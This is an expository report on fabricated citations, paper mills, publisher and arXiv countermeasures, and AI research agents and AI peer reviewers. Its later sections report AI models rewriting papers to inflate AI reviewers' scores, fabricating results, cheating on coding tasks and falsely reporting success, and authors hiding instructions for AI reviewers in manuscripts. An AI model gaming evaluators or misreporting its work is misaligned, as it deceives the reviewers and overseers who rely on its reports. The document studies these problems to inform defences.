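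Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, describe the largest search for such references. With their colleagues they examined 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 18, 2026, in four steps:

1. They extracted about 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that carried an identification number from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.
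2. They compared the title in each reference with the title PubMed or another database listed under that number, and flagged mismatches.
3. They used software rules and a language model to remove formatting problems, such as an author's shortened version of a real title.
4. They searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated, and one that appeared under a different number counted as an ordinary error.

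They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates apparently count each fabricated reference, since some papers had several. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026, or about 36 per 10,000.

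Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and found that the system was right about 91% of the references it had classed as fabricated. The reviewers disagreed with each other fairly often, so even a person cannot always tell an invented reference from a badly garbled one. Errors of this size could not produce a rise of more than tenfold.

The true rate is probably higher, because the method skipped every reference without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no number of its own, so the method could catch one only if the reference carried another paper's number. The team says the skipped references were mostly websites, books and reports, but they would also include invented papers cited without a number. The team did not measure how many fabricated references it missed.

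Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not distinguish between paper mills, deliberate misconduct by authors, and careless use of AI. The timing points to language models, but paper mills, dishonest authors and careless authors all use them. A researcher with genuine results might ask a model to fill a gap in the introduction and fail to check what it supplied. That negligence is a reason to wonder what else the researcher did not check, but it does not show that the experiment is fake. Carelessness is a more likely explanation for a paper with one invented reference among 50 than for a paper with ten invented references.

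Invented references may not last much longer than tortured phrases as a marker of fake papers. Anyone can look up a reference, so a mill can check its own list before submitting. The formulaic NHANES papers may also have flawless references, because they can cite plenty of earlier papers on the same subject.

### What journals check now

Many publishers send manuscripts through the shared STM Integrity Hub, and some also check whether authors have sent a manuscript to several journals at once. Maupin and colleagues warn that a language model can help authors evade this check too, by rewording the manuscript for each journal. They want publishers to share a register that identifies submissions by their dataset and research question, which rewording would not change.

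Some publishers have stopped relying on software to deal with formulaic papers and have restricted the type of study instead. PLOS and Frontiers announced in 2025 that they would no longer consider papers based only on NHANES without additional work, such as testing the result in other data. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, quote the editor-in-chief of *PLOS ONE* as saying that the journal's rejection rate for such papers rose from 40% to 94%.

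This is one of the few measured results of the new checks, and it shows that a journal can stop publishing papers that follow a template. It does not show how many of the rejected papers were bad. Ide and Nakayama worry about honest exploratory work and about editors who mistake inexperience for fraud. Suchak and colleagues suggest a standard rejection letter that carries that risk, because it tells the author that many such studies come from paper mills. Maupin and colleagues think the restrictions may have diverted low-quality submissions elsewhere more than reduced them, as happened when databases removed the journals that mills had been using.

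The requirement for a second dataset is the most promising part of the policy. A fluke association has only about a 5% chance of reaching significance again in unrelated data, and half of those repeats would point in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, all five false findings would usually fail. A producer with access to many datasets could still search for associations that pass twice, but would have to run about 20 times as many tests for each paper, or 40 times if the direction also had to match. A real association with a misleading cause, like the one between vitamin D and depression, could easily pass.

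Checking references is simpler, and Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals do it automatically at submission. In May 2026 arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The rule penalizes carelessness rather than the use of AI. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

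Identity checks have also become stricter. Until January 2026, a new author could qualify to post on arXiv with an academic email address. Now an established author also has to vouch for them (Gault, 2026). An academic address was never strong evidence of identity, as the block of university accounts behind Hindawi's table tennis paper shows. Endorsements are harder to buy in bulk, but mills may still be able to buy some, since they have already paid journal editors for bigger favors.

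### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Checking manuscripts takes time, and the number of manuscripts has grown faster than the number of people willing to read them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. arXiv's moderators are volunteers who decide whether papers meet basic standards but do not review them in full.

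On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three awaiting a decision. Boboris explains that people used to be able to write papers only so fast, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that practical limit. AI has removed it, so arXiv introduced a temporary official limit while it improves its tools. Its announcement, which Gault quotes, mentions "thin papers of narrow scope" and single studies split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submitted many of the bad papers and delayed other people's work by days or weeks.

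Despite the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and the number might have been higher without it. But a cap on each person can do little about growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each. It also applies only to the person who submits, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

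The cap would barely affect a paper mill with many customers, because each customer needs only an occasional paper. It would work better against a single person running an AI system that writes papers by itself.

The cap also affects honest people who work quickly. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record based on how much its volunteers can read, and that even rejected submissions count toward the limit. Avasthi argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can finish real studies in days, and that the work is still theirs if they choose the questions and judge the results. This is a fair criticism of a permanent cap, but a temporary one is easier to defend, because without it fast researchers' papers take up moderators' time and leave less for everyone else's.

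### Explaining the paper on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a different approach for its 2027 meeting. Its organizers worry less about false results than about papers whose authors don't understand them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI makes it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Such a paper can be correct even if its authors can't answer a basic question at the conference.

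STOC's call for papers allows authors to use AI, but they must disclose substantive use, which doesn't include help with grammar or clarity. Each author can be named on at most five submissions. The conference posts every submission publicly under its authors' names, so a bad paper can damage their reputation even if the committee rejects it.

Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI-made slides but not an AI-generated presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

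This requirement tests whether an author can discuss the work, which most other checks ignore. International Publisher's customers could put their names on papers about subjects they knew nothing about because no journal ever asked them to discuss the work. A video makes that harder, but a buyer could still rehearse a script written by a language model, and a recording allows no follow-up questions. Only one author has to appear, so a mill could supply one competent presenter and sell the other author positions. The rule may also disadvantage honest researchers who speak English badly, although STOC says it will ignore production quality.

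The rules did not keep submissions down. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list reached 1,665 before the video deadline, after which some may have dropped out. According to the organizers, submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, grew even faster, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. Watching a 25-minute video for every submission would take about 700 hours for STOC, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, and 25,000 hours for ICLR.

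## 2024 to 2026: papers by AI research agents and how reviewers judged them

People who produce formulaic health papers still have to pick a dataset, run the software and put the text together, but a research agent can do all of that itself. The best-known early agent is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024 and rebuilt in 2025. It works only on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer.

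### How an agent produces a paper

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how the AI Scientist works:

1. A language model proposes research ideas on a given topic, searches a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work.
2. It writes the code for an experiment and runs it. If the program crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again. The 2025 version tries many variants in parallel, and a model picks the most promising ones to develop further.
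3. It plots the results, and a model that can read images looks for problems such as missing labels.
4. It writes the paper from its notes, using a conference's template, and searches for work to cite.
5. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished paper.

In the 2025 version, this takes from several hours to more than 15.

Developers can use review scores to evaluate an agent's finished papers, select the best of many drafts, or train the model to produce high-scoring papers more often. Only selection and training optimize for acceptance, because evaluating finished papers does not affect which papers the agent puts forward.

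The AI Scientist's developers used their reviewer as a final test, but such a test can easily become a filter. Yamada and colleagues also used the review scores to compare language models and amounts of computing power. A developer who then adopts the best-scoring setup is selecting for high scores, even if nobody filters individual papers.

### The AI Scientist's three workshop papers

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside assessment of the 2024 version, reports that the system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven of the papers it produced. The assessment also found that the reviewer could not interpret figures or tables and that its reviews lacked the depth that academic evaluation needs.

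In 2025 the developers submitted three papers generated by the new version to a workshop at ICLR, with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it. The developers withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any paper that passed. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the paper was about unexpected obstacles to a method for helping neural networks generalize. The workshop rejected the other two, which were about mislabeled training data and detecting crop pests.

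This was the first time a paper written entirely by AI had passed standard peer review, but the workshop was easy to get into. It accepted 70% of submissions, so about two out of three average papers would have been accepted. It had also asked for interesting negative results, which probably suited an agent whose ideas often failed.

People also chose which papers to submit. At each stage the team kept the most promising outputs, checking that the idea suited the workshop and that the code ran and did what the paper described. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the agent would still have written the same three papers, among others. But the reviewers would then have had to judge the others too, and they had no way to check the code.

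The team's own researchers concluded that one paper was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. The common faults they listed were naive ideas, code that did not implement the idea correctly, a lack of rigor, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations.

Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, where two committees judged the same papers. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human committees accepted only 17% of the papers that their counterpart had rejected. The human committees more often made the opposite error, rejecting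 a paper that the other committee had accepted.

The comparison is rough because the two conferences received different papers, but the difference matters for an agent that can write many papers. If 10 of an agent's 100 papers deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would, at these rates, accept about eight of those 10 and 47 of the other 90. Human reviewers would accept about five of the good papers and 15 of the bad ones.

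By the time *Nature* published the full account of the AI Scientist in 2026, the system's models were well out of date. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a November study of peer review, discloses in a note that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the code and text. People supplied the idea and outlined the experiments, then supervised and edited the work.

### Agents4Science

In October 2025, researchers mostly from Stanford held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every complete paper from 1 to 6. The organizers had refined the instructions to bring the models' scores closer to human scores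 on earlier ICLR papers. Human experts who had not seen the AI reviews then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0, and the organizers accepted 48.

The average correlation between the scores of any two models was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement about which papers are better and 0 is none. Their average scores also varied widely, from 2.30 for GPT-5 to 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. A paper that received a 3 from both GPT-5 and Claude could still reach the human experts if Gemini gave it a 6.

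On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09, and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale. One of Gemini's reviews described a paper about generating human-like text as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer of the same paper suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the good results. Some of the gap arises because the organizers chose the 79 papers for their high AI scores, and such a selection will include papers that the models happened to overrate.

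The AI reviewers caught real mistakes. One found that a paper's text and table gave different values for the same statistic, and all three found contradictions between the abstract and the body of another paper. Nobody can tell from the conference how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected, because no human expert read the other 174 papers.

Papers produced almost entirely by AI were accepted less often than those with more human involvement. Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of every stage in 23.3% of the submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. That implies an acceptance rate of about 12% for these papers and 21% for the rest. One of the accepted papers came from a research agent called Denario. *The Denario project* (2025) reports that this paper received the maximum score, although the agent had worked on a laptop with a very limited dataset and made only five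 training passes through it.

The Agents4Science organizers also ran a program that looked up every reference, and it flagged at least one possibly made-up reference in about 56% of the submissions. Some authors elsewhere have hidden text in manuscripts to steer AI reviewers, and a scan at Agents4Science found two such attempts.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

Most authors at Agents4Science were presumably trying to do real research. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an author fabricates it. The team took the AI Scientist's software, removed the experiments, and had GPT-5 write machine learning papers with invented results. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers. Nobody tampered with these reviewers, whereas Hindawi's special issues had published nonsense because paper mills had captured the people who decided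 what to publish.

To set passing scores, the team first had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. It chose a strict threshold of 7, which would pass about 32% of these submissions, roughly the share ICLR had accepted. It also chose a looser threshold of 6.67, above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance. The team then tried six ways of presenting the invented results. Depending on which it used, between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed the strict threshold, and between 49% and 82% passed the looser one. At the strict threshold, the least successful approach did about as well as real submissions, and the most successful passed about twice as often.

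At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, and most of these concerns came from o3. But o3 still gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. The model evidently treated possible fabrication as one weakness among several. A human editor would probably stop the process until the authors explained themselves.

Jiang and colleagues then explicitly asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in 50 invented papers and 50 real ones. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed the strict threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of that second increase may have come from the real papers. The best detector, o3, classified 67% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the genuine ones. At a journal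 where 5% of submissions were fabricated, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. The other two models caught none of the fabricated papers.

These results are limited to reviews by 2025 models that read each paper once, could not search the literature or run code, and had no human help. The study did not give the papers to human reviewers, who see much the same material and might also have accepted many of them. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with the models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

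### What the 2026 audits found

*BadScientist* tested whether reviewers would accept entirely fabricated papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether language models notice individual mistakes. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR manuscripts, for example by changing a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results table. Each error was detectable from the manuscript alone. Two open-weight models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper. They never noticed when a sentence reversed the direction of a trend. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

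The models' scores barely separated good papers from bad. Given only the text, the models scored every group of papers between 7.0 and 7.2 on average, including the group that people had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4. But both models were fairly old, and Alharbi did not ask people to look for the same errors, so it is unclear how much better a busy human reviewer would have done.

A newer model did much better at scoring. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, had GPT-5.4 follow an elaborate review procedure to score 100 submissions to ICLR 2026, whose outcomes the model could not have seen in training. A randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 87% of the time. When the same model received only a paragraph of instructions, the figure was 80%. In a larger set of 300 papers, which a cheaper model scored, ICLR had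 rejected 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the papers overall.

Georgantas makes the reviewing tool, but fixed the hypotheses before comparing any scores with outcomes. The sample is a bigger problem because it contained far more of the conference's top papers than a normal batch would, and these are easier to tell from rejected ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used 8,015 ICLR papers, each with at least one human review and at least one that a detector classed as AI-generated. By the same measure, the AI reviews' scores predicted the decision 71% of the time and the human scores 82%. This may overstate the human reviewers' advantage, since most papers had more human reviews than AI ones and averaging more scores is more reliable.

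Baumann and colleagues also found that AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Human reviewers' scores correlate about as weakly with each other. According to *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), Baumann's team put that correlation at between 0.14 and 0.18 for ICLR. AI reviewers' scores correlate more strongly with one another, at 0.49, almost the same as at Agents4Science. Averaging several reviews cancels out errors that differ from reviewer to reviewer, but not errors that all the reviewers share. A paper that exploits one AI reviewer's biases may therefore do well with the others.

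Reviewers' comments are also becoming more alike. Gusev used a language model to extract the separate criticisms from ICLR reviews and match those that raised the same problem. The average overlap between two reviews of one paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than other reviews of the same paper. But overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, so either the detector misses much AI use or something else is also changing. A third review is still useful, but it now adds about 5.5 new problems to the first two, down from 6.1. A program committee would not notice that drop from reading one review at a time.

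In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews focus more on summarizing the paper and less on its originality and whether others could replicate the work. Replicability is one of the few things a reviewer can ask about that makes fabrication harder. AI reviews can also contain false statements about the paper. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted such statements into human reviews and found that general fact-checking programs did little better than chance at identifying the altered reviews.

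Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Baumann and colleagues report that survey participants at AAAI 2026, an AI conference that supplied an AI review alongside the human ones, preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Gusev describes a randomized trial at ICML 2026 in which letting reviewers make limited use of language models lengthened their reviews by 5.5% to 7% and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. This suggests the risk is much smaller when a person still makes the judgment.

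Most of these audits will understate what the newest models can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined over 18,000 academic papers that evaluate AI and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 were still the most common main models in papers from early 2026. But a better score on ordinary submissions does not show that a reviewer is safe to optimize against. People wrote Georgantas's papers for human reviewers, and nobody had selected or edited them to get a better review from GPT-5.4.

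### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

The simplest way to optimize a paper for an AI reviewer is to show a language model the review and ask for a rewrite. Baumann and colleagues did this with 60 ICLR papers, without running new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Most changes were stylistic, such as using words like "robust" and "consistent" more often. When the rewrites changed the substance, they mostly added interpretations that the results did not support.

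Hatzel and colleagues tried a longer version on 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences. In each of ten rounds, one model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response. They also had it rescore unedited papers, a necessary control because its scores vary between runs.

| What the model could change | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same paper, rescored) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
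| Surface wording and structure only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Wording, with no explicit ban on deeper changes | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Surface edits helped, but they don't account for the full 36%, since 27% of the papers rose with no edits. Permission to fabricate helped less than expected. The model rarely used it and mostly added to the description of the methods, which may have introduced contradictions that the next review penalized. The experiment in the third row used instructions close to those of Baumann and colleagues but produced no clear improvement, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the models and the setup. Neither team asked people to compare the papers before and after editing, and some of the edits may have made the papers easier to read.

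AI reviewers may also prefer AI-written papers from the start. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that they gave such papers higher scores than matched papers by people. Two human judges then compared the papers in each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the AI paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of their 30 judgments (57%) and the AI paper in 10 (33%). This is weak evidence because the sample is small and these were the pairs where the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong.

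### A model trained on review scores

At least one team has trained a paper-writing model on review scores. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first trained a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of about 4,200 ICLR papers. They then trained a second model, also called CycleResearcher, on accepted papers and had it write three papers from the same list of references. CycleReviewer scored all three. The team adjusted CycleResearcher to make text like the highest-scoring paper more likely and text like the lowest-scoring one less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

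To save time, the team had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results. The reward therefore could not favor true findings over false ones. It could improve only the idea, the design of the experiment and the writing.

The training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36 and the share of papers that CycleReviewer would accept from 30% to 35%. Filtering had a much larger effect. When the team generated 100 papers and kept the best, the average rose to 7.02, well above what CycleReviewer gave to papers that real conferences had accepted. Three human experts then read papers selected this way.

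| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| AI Scientist (2024 version) | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

CycleReviewer rated CycleResearcher's filtered papers far above accepted papers, but human experts rated them below the average ICLR submission, which scored 5.5. CycleReviewer gave accepted papers lower scores than people did, yet it overrated the AI Scientist's papers by about 0.7 points and CycleResearcher's by 2.2. Goodhart's law would predict the larger gap for CycleResearcher, because only its papers were selected for high scores from CycleReviewer.

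Some of the gain from filtering may have been luck. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If all 100 drafts were equally good and CycleReviewer's scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.66 points, the best draft would score about 1.66 points above average:

5.36 + 2.5 × 0.66 ≈ 7.0

Nobody knows how much of the variation was chance, but the example shows that filtering can produce high scores without selecting a better paper.

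The comparison with human scores is rough because the scores for accepted papers came from ICLR's own reviewers, not the three experts, and the two columns do not always cover the same papers. The experts did prefer CycleResearcher's papers to the AI Scientist's, so its papers had some merit. More importantly, the experts rated no papers from before the training, so the study cannot show whether training on the scores made the papers better or worse by human standards. It shows only that a given score from the reviewer model did not indicate the same quality in these papers as in ordinary ones.

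A better reviewer model would provide a better reward for training a writing model. *PaperCritic* (2026) describes training a reviewer with reinforcement learning, using rewards for the individual points it raises about a paper. But a developer could also train a writing model to score well with that reviewer, which would still have only the manuscript as evidence.

### Reviewers that run the code

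Results are easier to check in machine learning than in cancer biology, because a reviewer can repeat many of the experiments by running a program. Several projects from 2026 do this automatically. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that runs code to see whether the results support or contradict particular claims. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a tool for reviewing papers by research agents that looks for the code behind each claim, runs it, and compares the results with the paper.

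Running a paper's code can reveal problems that no reader of the manuscript would see. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a published paper that states a setting its released code does not use. The mismatch could easily be an honest mistake, and *From Prose to Properties* tested too few papers to show how common such errors are. AI systems, rather than human experts, checked the design of its tests.

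*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a larger change, in which the conference would run the code and generate the first description of the work that reviewers see. Authors could correct the code or reply to the reviewers, but they could not edit the description. This would remove most of the benefit of rewriting a paper to please the reviewer, and people would still make the decision.

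For now, many agents do not keep the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and the logs of what ran. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can reproduce a result exactly. Without the seed and the log, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a number in the paper came from a run at all.

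Even an exact rerun is weaker evidence than a proof that a computer has checked line by line, because it confirms only that the code produces the reported number. An agent that tries dozens of variants and writes up only the best one can mislead readers, just as NHANES authors may have done by leaving out failed tests. Rerunning the published experiment would not reveal the omitted variants, but a complete log of every run would if the agent could not edit it.

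## What paper mills predict for automated research

A research agent is in much the same position as a paper mill if its developer trains it on review scores or submits only its highest-scoring papers. In both cases, acceptance is the goal, the reviewer reads only the manuscript, and another attempt takes very little effort.

Unlike mills, which deceive journals on purpose, an agent may not intend to deceive. A 2016 simulation suggests that this difference matters less than it seems.

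### Laboratories that never cheat

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish and never fabricate anything. Each lab tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. It has a certain power (*W*), meaning its chance of detecting a true effect, and it puts a certain effort (*e*), from 1 to 100, into avoiding false positives:

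false positive rate = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

chance of starting a study in a given round = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Labs can publish all new positive results but no new negative ones. After each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. Among another ten randomly chosen labs, the one that has gained the most from publishing founds a new lab, which copies its founder's methods with small random changes.

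In one set of simulations, Smaldino and McElreath held power at 80%, as if institutions enforced the part of rigor that they could measure, and let effort change. Every lab started with an effort of 75. Over many generations effort collapsed, because careless labs published more and so had more imitators. The formulas show how much a lab gains by going from the starting level to the minimum:

| Over 100 rounds | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
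|---|---|---|
| Studies started | about 63 | 100 |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | about 3 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes more true findings than the careful one, but only 8 of its 68 papers are true, and a reader cannot tell which. Automated research could likewise increase the number of true results while making the literature harder to use.

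Smaldino and McElreath then had the simulated labs repeat one another's published results. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Effort still fell, although more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. In a simplified version, careful labs did better on average when there was enough replication, but the highest scores went to a few careless labs that were lucky enough not to be caught. The simulation copies the highest-scoring labs, so effort could still fall. Keeping the best of 100 drafts, as the CycleResearcher team did, also favors drafts that did well by luck.

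The simulation shows only what can happen under its assumptions. Real hiring committees consider more than the number of papers, as Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge, and journals publish some negative results. The historical evidence is weaker than the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Power to detect a small effect averaged only 24% and did not rise over time. This shows that decades of advice failed to improve methods, but not that selection made them worse.

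The simulation fits agents better than laboratories in one respect. A developer can compare several versions of an agent and copy the best-scoring one within days, while a lab's habits take years to spread through its students.

### What an attempt costs

An attempt to publish pays when

chance of acceptance × value of acceptance > cost of the attempt

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that an accepted paper is worth $1,000 to its producer and that an empty paper, one that adds nothing to knowledge, has a 10% chance of acceptance. An attempt is then worth up to $100. Someone who needs a week to write the paper would lose money, but someone whose agent needs $20 of computing would gain $80 on average. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

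1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real attempts are not fully independent. AI reviewers tend to agree with one another, so a paper that one of them rejects will probably do worse than average with the next. But a producer can revise the paper after each rejection, which raises its chances of acceptance.

When empty papers take less work to produce, more are submitted, and they make up a larger share of what journals publish even if reviewers are as good at rejecting them as before. Suppose authors submit 10,000 genuine papers and reviewers accept 30% of them, or 3,000. If there are also 1,000 empty papers and reviewers accept 10% of them, those 100 are about 3% of everything accepted. If there are 30,000 empty papers, the same rate lets in 3,000, which is half of everything accepted. To bring the share back down to 3%, reviewers would have to accept only one empty paper in 300, while reading more than three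 times as many submissions.

Limiting the number of attempts, as arXiv does, or making each one more work, as STOC does with its video, may therefore work better than asking reviewers to be stricter. Requiring more work also discourages empty papers more than genuine ones. In this example, an author with a 30% chance of acceptance can justify spending three times as much on an attempt as a producer with a 10% chance.

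### Five predictions

If agents respond to these incentives as mills did, their developers should expect five things.

Producers will put their effort into whatever is checked. Mills gave editors a medically relevant title and plausible blots, and producers of formulaic health papers use real government data. Language models that rewrote papers to please an AI reviewer mostly changed the style. Outside publishing, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But these tasks left no honest way to succeed. On difficult but feasible research problems, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found no cheating in the final submissions of four of the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn had designed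 the prompts and tasks to discourage cheating, so this partly shows that careful design works.

Markers that people know about will disappear, but apparently only once they hurt the producers. Tortured phrases have probably become less common since their peak, but they were still plentiful at conferences that never rejected papers for them. Invented references were still increasing in early 2026, although anyone can check whether a reference exists. If developers include a check for a marker in training, agents could lose the marker faster than mills did, because training would remove it without anyone deciding to hide it.

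Work will move to topics and venues where checking is weak relative to the reward for acceptance. The broker ARDA replaced journals on its list as databases removed them, and mill papers cluster in a few areas of biology that suit a template. A mill will also accept a harder check if the reward is large enough, and a place in a respected journal is worth more. In July 2026 Retraction Watch reported that papers from a suspected mill network had reached major journals and the conferences of leading medical societies. There is little evidence yet on whether agents behave the same way. The AI Scientist's paper passed review at a lenient workshop, but its developers had arranged the test with the organizers.

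Evaluators will become targets for manipulation. Mills bribed editors and installed their own guest editors at Hindawi. Automated research can exploit an AI reviewer without bribery, because training on the reviewer's scores or filtering papers by them can favor whatever it overrates. CycleResearcher's filtered papers scored far higher with its reviewer model than with human experts. Some human authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. A publisher can dismiss a corrupt editor, but a weakness in a popular reviewer model affects every journal that uses it until someone fixes the model.

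Corrections will lag behind the volume of papers. Journals retract far fewer papers than mills probably publish, and they often wait for outsiders to investigate. The preprint server Research Square withdrew three manuscripts by a member of the suspected network only after Retraction Watch had exposed the network. In the clearest counterexample, OpenAI withdrew three faulty mathematics papers within a day of posting them.

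Evidence from paper mills supports all five predictions, though mills adapt only when a check hurts their business. There is good evidence that agents can learn to satisfy a check or exploit an evaluator. There is much less evidence that the other three predictions hold for agents, partly because few people have yet used agents to publish on a large scale.

### How agents differ from mills

Mills fabricate because real research is slow and expensive. Agents can make research much cheaper when the experiments run on a computer. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same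 coding model and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Twice as efficient means reaching the same score in half the computing time. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

An agent that can get a real result for $282 has less reason to invent one, but inventing one is still cheaper, since a language model can rewrite a whole paper for about $0.25. An agent gains from doing the work honestly only if its reward depends on the result. In TasteVal it did, because a program scored each solution on data the model had not seen, and a persuasive description did not raise the score.

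Most research has no such score. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the problems, telling the model that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who did have the score. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance.

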